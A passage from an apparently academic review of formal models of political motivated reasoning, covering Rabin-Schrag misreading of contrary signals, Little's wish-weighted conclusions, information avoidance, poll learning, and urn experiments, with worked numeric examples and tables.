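If many partisans mean what they say, a theory of motivated reasoning has to explain how wanting something to be true leads people to sincerely believe it. Verbal theories can leave that step vague, but a formal model has to specify whether the bias affects how voters perceive news, what they remember, what they conclude, or what they choose to read. Models that locate the bias in different places make different predictions about the same voter, such as whether more evidence will eventually correct a false belief.

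### Misreading contrary evidence

The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag model the bias as an error in how people perceive evidence. In their 1999 article *First Impressions Matter*, a learner starts out undecided between two claims and receives a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong. Once she leans toward one claim, she correctly reads every signal that supports it, but she has a fixed probability of misreading a contrary signal as supportive. She doesn't know she does this, and she applies Bayes' rule to the signals she thinks she saw.

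Suppose each signal is right two times in three, a likelihood ratio of 2, and the learner misreads half of the signals that contradict her current belief as supporting it. If the first signal is wrong, she becomes 67% confident in a falsehood. After that, a third of the signals support the falsehood and she misreads half of the rest, so two in three seem to her to support it, as she would expect if it were true. Her chance of ever returning to even odds is one in two at 67% confidence and one in sixteen at 94%. About 24% of such learners grow ever more certain of the falsehood, however much evidence they receive. If they read every signal correctly, practically all of them would reach the truth.

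This trap exists only if people misread evidence often enough, and how often depends on the quality of the evidence. When signals are right with probability θ, a learner on the wrong side tends to drift further from the truth only if she misreads contrary signals with a probability above 1 − 1/(2θ). For signals that are right three times in four, as in Hill's experiment, the threshold is one in three. Hill's participants gave contrary signals 59% of their proper weight, roughly what we would expect if they misread one in five. On that estimate, they were biased but misread too few signals to fall into the trap.

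In this model, the learner misreads evidence because of what she already believes, not what she wants to believe, so it describes confirmation bias without a motive. If she instead misread evidence that went against her wishes, the result would be more extreme. With the same parameter values, she would end up certain of what she wanted to believe, whether or not it was true. Experiments in which partisans on both sides move toward the truth are evidence against misreading on that scale.

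### A simulated citizen with feelings

Lodge and Taber's computer simulation, John Q. Public, puts the bias in memory. They built it with Sung-youn Kim (a different Kim from the author of the health care experiments) and described it in a 2010 article, *A Computational Model of the Citizen as Motivated Reasoner*. The program puts numbers on their network picture of memory by calculating how active each idea is at any moment. In simplified form:

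activation = recent and frequent use + links to ideas now in mind + match with the current feeling

The most active ideas come to mind, and the simulated citizen's attitude then moves part of the way toward the feelings attached to them:

new attitude = old attitude + adjustment rate × (average feeling in mind − old attitude)

Suppose a supporter rates a candidate at +2 and hears a damaging claim worth −3. The adjustment rate is 0.2, so the rating moves a fifth of the way toward the average feeling in mind. If only the claim is in mind, the rating falls to +1. If the candidate's name also brings up three pleasant memories worth +2 each, the average is +0.75 and the rating falls only to +1.75. The memories weaken the claim's effect even though the supporter has not misread it.

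Kim, Taber and Lodge used the program to simulate the 2000 US presidential campaign and compared the results with changes in candidate ratings recorded by surveys. The simulated citizens responded to events, kept much of their earlier attitudes and polarized, as real voters did. A Bayesian learning model had trouble reproducing the persistence and polarization, and the researchers concluded that motivated reasoning explained the difference. But Bullock showed that Bayesians who differ in certainty can also keep disagreeing or diverge, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the particular Bayesian model tested than against Bayesian learning in general.

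### Trading plausibility against desirability

Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, puts the bias in the conclusion. The trade-off is the one behind the wish factor, between what the evidence supports and what the voter would like to believe, but here the voter settles on a single best guess. This is the conclusion x that maximizes the following sum:

log(posterior density at x) + value of believing x

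The logarithm represents the accuracy motive, and the value term represents the directional motive. When accuracy counts for more, the conclusion moves toward what the evidence supports. This fits the results of the payment experiments, as Little notes.

In *Motivated reasoning and democratic accountability*, Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2021) apply the idea of motivated beliefs to voters judging an incumbent. If the evidence leaves a voter with a normal posterior with mean m and variance v, the log density at x is −(x − m)²/(2v) plus a constant. How the voter's wish changes this belief depends on the wish's functional form.

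If the wish is linear, the voter gains b for every unit by which the conclusion rises. Setting the slope of the sum to zero gives −(x − m)/v + b = 0, so:

conclusion = m + bv

A supporter has a positive b and an opponent a negative one, so their conclusions differ. But when the evidence improves by one unit, m and both conclusions rise by one unit. The distortion grows with v because an unsure voter has more room to believe something pleasant.

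The wish can also be a pull toward a target t, such as the voter's earlier opinion or general liking for the politician. If the voter pays a penalty of (d/2)(x − t)² for ending up away from the target, then:

conclusion = (m + dvt) ÷ (1 + dv)

Now a one-unit improvement in the evidence raises the conclusion by only 1/(1 + dv). With v = 1 and d = 0.5, that is two-thirds of a unit. (Little and colleagues write the penalty as δ(x − t)², which makes the denominator 1 + 2δv, so their δ is half of d.)

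| Voter (v = 1) | Conclusion when m = 2 | Conclusion when m = 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motive | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Supporter, linear wish (b = 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Opponent, linear wish (b = −1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Supporter, pull toward 4 (d = 0.5) | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Opponent, pull toward −4 (d = 0.5) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The voters with linear wishes behave much like the people in Coppock's experiments, who disagreed but changed their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. Such parallel updating is therefore compatible with strong directional motives.

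Both formulas also illustrate the equivalence Little demonstrated in 2025. A linear wish has the same effect as changing the mean of the prior, and a pull has the same effect as an extra piece of evidence pointing to the target with precision d. So a voter who responds too little because of a pull looks like a Bayesian who was surer to begin with.

### Why unresponsive voters weaken politicians' incentives

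The two kinds of wish affect elections differently. Little and colleagues use "divergence" for the gap between supporters and opponents, and "desensitization" for the reduced response to performance. In their model, the performance voters see combines the incumbent's ability, effort and luck. Voters want an able incumbent and allow for the effort they expect when judging ability, so an incumbent who works less than expected will seem less able than they are. The median voter (the one in the middle) decides the election, and how hard the incumbent works depends on how much a little extra effort improves the chance of winning.

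Desensitization always reduces that effort. For example, suppose ability and luck each have a variance of 2, which gives the posterior a variance of 1, and other campaign events add a variance of 1. If the median voter has no motive, the incumbent's chance of re-election in a tied race rises at a rate of 14 percentage points per unit of effort. If that voter has a pull with d = 0.5 and the race is still tied, the rate falls to 11, so the incumbent has about a fifth less to gain from doing the job well.

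Divergence in voters' beliefs can raise or lower the incumbent's effort. If the median voter favors neither side, partisans moving toward opposite extremes make no difference. If the median voter leans toward one side, stronger wishes push that voter's conclusion further that way. This affects effort only by making the race closer or more lopsided. In the same example, an incumbent who is one unit ahead or behind gains 11 points per unit of effort, compared with 14 in a tied race. Polarization can therefore increase effort when it helps a trailing incumbent catch up, but it reduces effort when it makes a close race safe.

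The model is a useful correction to the idea that partisan disagreement in itself must undermine accountability. But the danger it identifies is unresponsive voters, whatever the cause. A median voter who had no preferred conclusion but was very sure of an earlier opinion would weaken incentives in the same way. The model also implies that researchers should study voters in the middle, whereas much of the evidence on motivated reasoning concerns committed partisans. Voters in the middle can be motivated reasoners too. In the version where a voter's conclusion is pulled toward their liking for the incumbent, even a neutral voter's conclusion moves toward zero.

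### Protecting a politician by blaming the press

In Little's model, a wish to believe one thing can distort beliefs about another, as it did with trust in the coin-flipping source. Similarly, a voter who wants to think well of a politician may misjudge a newspaper that criticizes the politician, because a voter who believes the criticism is undeserved has to explain it some other way, such as by concluding that the newspaper is unreliable.

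Suppose a newspaper's report on a politician is the sum of her true performance, the paper's slant and random error. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before the report appears. The report comes in at −3, which is very critical. A reader with no wish spreads the blame evenly, but the other readers do not:

| Reader | Politician's performance | Paper's slant | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wish | −1 | −1 | −1 |
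| Supporter (b = 1.5) | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Opponent (b = −1.5) | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each row adds up to −3, so all three readers can account for the report. The supporter concludes that the politician is doing an average job and that the paper is hostile and careless. The opponent thinks the paper was nearly fair. Little sees a link to the "hostile media" effect, in which partisans on opposite sides disagree about which way the news is biased. He adds that strong partisans may come to distrust all neutral media and put more trust in inaccurate sources.

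The same mathematics applies to people judging themselves. Someone who wants to think highly of their own ability but has not had much success can conclude that discrimination held them back. According to Little, this may be why some members of advantaged groups believe they are the real victims of discrimination.

Readers who started out with different views of the newspaper could produce the same table even if wishes did not affect their beliefs. To test whether wishes are responsible, a researcher would have to change how much people care about the politician and see whether their opinion of the newspaper changes too.

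### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a belief by avoiding information. Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, extends Little's approach to the decision whether to receive a signal. The voter has a linear wish of strength α and a prior with variance σ₀². The signal would remove a share λ of that variance, so λ is higher for more precise signals.

A voter who knows about their own bias does not expect the signal to be good or bad news on average. But it will leave them less uncertain, which gives them less room to believe what they like. They therefore accept the signal only if it brings some other benefit of at least:

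½ × α² × λ × σ₀²

With α = 2 and σ₀² = 1, this voter needs a benefit of 0.2 to want a signal that removes a tenth of the uncertainty, and a benefit of 1.8 to want one that removes nine-tenths. More informative signals are therefore less attractive to this voter. People with stronger wishes also need a larger benefit.

Information might help a voter make a better decision. Bronnikov supposes that a voter who acts on a mistaken belief loses ℓ times the square of the error. The voter then seeks information only if ℓ is at least ½α², which is 2 in this example. For one citizen among millions, ℓ is close to zero, so the model predicts that people will avoid political information much more than information about, say, their own car.

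Bronnikov also considers voters who do not know they are biased and concludes that they accept any free signal. This seems to understate how much they want it. The derivation shifts the voter's belief by ½ασ₀², but in the linear case above the shift is twice as large. With the full shift, unaware voters would pay for the signal because they expect good news, and they would pay up to the amount that self-aware voters would have to be paid to accept it. Whether motivated people avoid or seek information then depends on how aware they are of their own bias.

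The model does not include slanted sources, so it cannot directly explain why Taber and Lodge's students mostly opened arguments from their own side. It could be extended by treating a friendly source as a vague signal. If the National Rifle Association would oppose gun control whatever the facts were, reading its arguments does little to threaten a gun owner's beliefs. Bronnikov cites experiments in which people showed more wishful thinking when patterns were harder to read, but those experiments tested how people interpret signals, not which ones they choose.

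### Learning from one poll after another

Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller (2022), in *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns*, study how voters update their beliefs from a series of polls as the race changes. Their model expresses a voter's certainty as a number of imaginary survey respondents. A voter whose prior is worth 1,000 respondents is as certain as a poll of 1,000 people would make them.

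Two parameters control learning. Before each new poll, the voter multiplies the size of the prior by d, the "stickiness" of earlier beliefs, because old information may be out of date. The voter then multiplies the size of the new poll by ρ, which reflects how precise the poll seems. The new expectation is the average over all the respondents that remain. If the prior and the poll started out the same size, the poll gets this much weight:

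ρ ÷ (d + ρ)

A partisan who dislikes a poll can therefore resist it in two ways, by doubting the poll (a lower ρ) or by holding on to the earlier belief (a higher d). Over a campaign with many polls of equal size, the weight on each new poll settles at 1 − d, whatever the value of ρ. A voter who thinks every poll is imprecise therefore stays unsure but still follows the polls, whereas a voter who holds on to earlier beliefs lags behind them.

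In the first experiment, 1,388 people recruited through Mechanical Turk followed a race between two invented parties. The researchers set participants' starting beliefs by showing them results from 100 similar districts, then showed them three polls of 1,000 people each. The estimates were about 0.30 for d and 0.11 for ρ. This value of ρ means that participants treated a poll of 1,000 people as if it had surveyed 110. Their discounting has some justification, because it implies an error about three times the usual sampling error, and Stoetzer and colleagues point out that research on the total error of real pre-election polls has reached a similar figure.

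In the second experiment, with 2,000 people in the fall of 2020, the candidates were a Democrat and a Republican, and the polls were attributed to Fox News or MSNBC. The table shows the results for Democrats.

| Democratic participants | Democrat leads | Republican leads |
|---|---|---|
| Stickiness of earlier beliefs (d), Fox News polls | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Stickiness of earlier beliefs (d), MSNBC polls | 0.35 | 0.55 |
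| Weight on a new poll, Fox News | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Weight on a new poll, MSNBC | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Democrats learned faster when their candidate was ahead, mainly because they let go of their earlier beliefs more readily. They also thought Fox News polls were more precise when the news was good (ρ = 0.17, compared with 0.09). Republicans gave a new poll a weight of about 0.15 in every case. After three Fox News polls showed the Democrat pulling ahead, the last at 58%, Democrats expected the Democrat to get 57% of the vote and Republicans expected 54%.

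Most earlier work on polls asked people how credible a poll was. This experiment suggests that such ratings would miss most of the bias, but it doesn't show that wishful thinking caused the bias. Joe Biden was gaining support at the time, and Stoetzer and colleagues acknowledge that Democrats may have found a Democratic surge more believable for that reason. That could also explain why only Democrats showed the pattern.

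### Learners who can hold only two possibilities in mind

All these models assume that people can do a lot of calculation. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues study what happens when they can't in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society). Their simulated learner keeps only a few hypotheses in mind, gives more weight to those that fit the evidence, drops the weak ones and generates replacements. Motives affect which replacements it generates, because preferred hypotheses come to mind more often.

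The experiment used a medical puzzle that participants had no stake in. A patient had one of four invented diseases, two of one type and two of another. Two tests, each right 70% of the time, gave conflicting results. In one condition, one result pointed to a common disease of the type a participant already thought more likely, and the other pointed to a rare disease of the other type. A perfect Bayesian who began 65% confident in the more likely type should have become 83% confident. Other participants had the opposite starting information, so the same test results should have moved the two groups' beliefs further apart.

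Among 314 American adults, 45% became more confident in this condition, compared with 31% in a control condition where no change was warranted, but the average change was no larger than in the control. A model of a learner that could hold only two hypotheses at a time fit the answers best. The data supported this model about nine times as strongly as the perfect Bayesian and about four times as strongly as a learner with ten hypotheses.

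Limited thinking therefore made people polarize less than they should have. In experiments on political evidence, then, a failure to polarize does not prove that people weighed the evidence well. The puzzle provides no evidence about wishes, but Gelpí and colleagues conclude from a further study that motives may affect which background information people consider relevant more than how they judge new evidence in isolation. This resembles the John Q. Public model, where bias also comes from what the person has in mind.

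### Beliefs as bets

*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) treats belief as an unconscious decision. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because of what there is to gain if God exists. In Rigoli's model, a person first calculates the probability of each hypothesis with Bayes' rule, then adds up the expected benefits of accepting it in the cases where it is true and where it is false. The person consciously believes whichever hypothesis has the higher total.

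Suppose the evidence makes climate change 70% likely, and a correct belief is worth 5 and a wrong one 2. Accepting climate change is then worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, and rejecting it is worth 2.9. If a woman's friends ridicule people who worry about the climate, and she values their respect at 2, accepting it is worth only 2.1 to her, so she rejects it. This is close to Kahan's account of identity-protective reasoning. The model also predicts sudden changes, because her belief flips once the social penalty exceeds 1.2.

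Rigoli's model distinguishes wanting a claim to be true from wanting to believe it. A voter who would benefit from a stable climate gets that benefit whenever the climate is stable, whatever she believes. The benefit adds the same amount to the expected value of each belief, so it doesn't affect which one she favors. Rigoli therefore predicts no general tendency toward wishful thinking, but a lean toward whichever belief would do less harm if it were wrong.

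An experiment Rigoli describes supports this. Participants judged how likely it was that a child would pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could respond to their judgment by building a fence than when he could do nothing. Underestimating the danger could do harm only if the father could build a fence. This may also explain why frightened voters believe the worst.

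Rigoli reports simulations but no new experiment. The model can produce backfire if it includes a penalty for agreeing with someone the person dislikes. Rigoli is wrong that theories without motives cannot explain backfire, because a Bayesian who distrusts a source enough can also move away from what it reports. The model's measure of confidence is also odd. It is the difference between the two totals, so doubling every benefit would double a person's confidence with no change in the evidence.

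### Picking the explanation one prefers

The December 2026 jobs report looked strong to one economist and weak to another because they had different models of the economy. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) tests whether people's wishes affect which model they use. In the experiment, 193 Purdue University students guessed which of two urns, X or Y, a computer had drawn a ball from. Each urn had two versions, on separate carts, and nobody knew which cart the computer had used.

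In one problem, Cart A held an urn X with 70% purple balls and an urn Y with 25%. On Cart B, the figures were 35% and 85%. A purple ball therefore suggests urn X if it came from Cart A and urn Y if it came from Cart B. Purple balls are more common on Cart B overall (60%, compared with 47.5%), so Cart B explains the draw a little better.

A Bayesian averages over the two carts and is 49% confident in urn X. A "best-fit" thinker picks Cart B, ignores Cart A and is only 29% confident. If both want the answer to be X, the wish multiplies the odds as in Little's formula. It also makes Cart A seem to fit better, because a purple ball is evidence for X only if it came from Cart A.

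| Confidence in urn X after a purple ball | No wish | Wish factor 1.5 | Wish factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 49% | 59% | 66% |
| Best-fit thinker | 29% | 38% | 85% |

The Bayesian's confidence rises smoothly. The best-fit thinker's confidence rises a little at first, but at a wish factor of about 1.7, Cart A becomes the better explanation and the belief jumps.

Qiao gave students a reason to hope for urn X by paying them about 13 cents more if the urn was X, whatever they guessed. In other rounds, both urns paid the same. Students could also win a prize for accurate guesses. Based on their answers in the equal-pay rounds, Qiao classified 132 students as Bayesian and 33 as best-fit thinkers, while 28 mostly ignored the balls. The extra payment raised confidence in urn X by 8.4 percentage points among best-fit thinkers, but by only 0.5 points, not a significant effect, among Bayesians.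 Across all students, the effect was 1.7 points. Best-fit thinkers were also more common among students with extreme views about the economy.

Under Rigoli's model, the extra payment should have had no effect, because students received it whether or not they believed in urn X. It had almost no effect on most students, but best-fit thinkers showed the kind of wishful thinking that the model rules out.

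It is less clear that the jump between carts explains the result. Qiao predicted a larger effect in problems where the two carts fit almost equally well, since even a weak wish could change the choice there. The estimates were in that direction but were not significant. The half-point shift among Bayesians also implies a wish factor of only about 1.02, whereas a best-fit thinker who judges the fit correctly needs at least 1.5 to switch carts in any of the problems. So the best-fit thinkers must have differed in some other way too, perhaps by having stronger wishes. The main analysis included only 33 of them. When Qiao let some types of student make larger errors than others, the number rose to 63 and the effect fell to 4.9 points, though it was still significantly larger than among Bayesians.

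Drawing balls from urns is very different from following politics, but political news usually comes with competing explanations, so partisans do not have to invent their own. A voter who settles on one explanation at a time might ignore several bad reports about a favored president and then change their mind all at once.

### Predictions that separate the models

Several of these models can explain why partisans disagree after seeing the same evidence. Their predictions differ more when a researcher changes the order or amount of evidence, or compares responses to good and bad news.

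| Source of the bias | Does the order of evidence matter? | What does more evidence do? | Do people respond equally to congenial and uncongenial news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading contrary signals | Yes, early signals count most | Can entrench a falsehood | No |
| Linear wish about the conclusion | No | Shrinks the distortion | Yes, and fully |
| Pull toward a target | No | Shrinks the distortion | Yes, but too little |
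| Choosing the best-fitting explanation | No, if the person judges all the evidence together | Can cause a sudden switch | Not when the explanation changes |

Little and Nunnari's first ballot-measure study found no order effect, which fits people wishing for a particular conclusion better than it fits them misreading the evidence. Their second study, in which people had a side to argue, did find an order effect, which suggests biased perception or memory instead. Neither a linear wish nor a simple pull is enough to explain asymmetric updating, such as that among Kim's hostile partisans, because under both, people respond to good and bad news in the same way.

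The models' predictions differ most when voters see a lot of evidence. If a linear wish is the only bias, a new signal as informative as everything the voter knew before halves the variance of the voter's belief, and therefore the distortion. A voter who misreads enough contrary signals instead becomes more certain of the falsehood. Hill's participants each saw only four signals, and Stoetzer and colleagues' saw three polls, too few to tell the models apart with any confidence. An experiment with several dozen signals of known accuracy, in random order, would show whether early signals keep their influence and whether partisans eventually agree.
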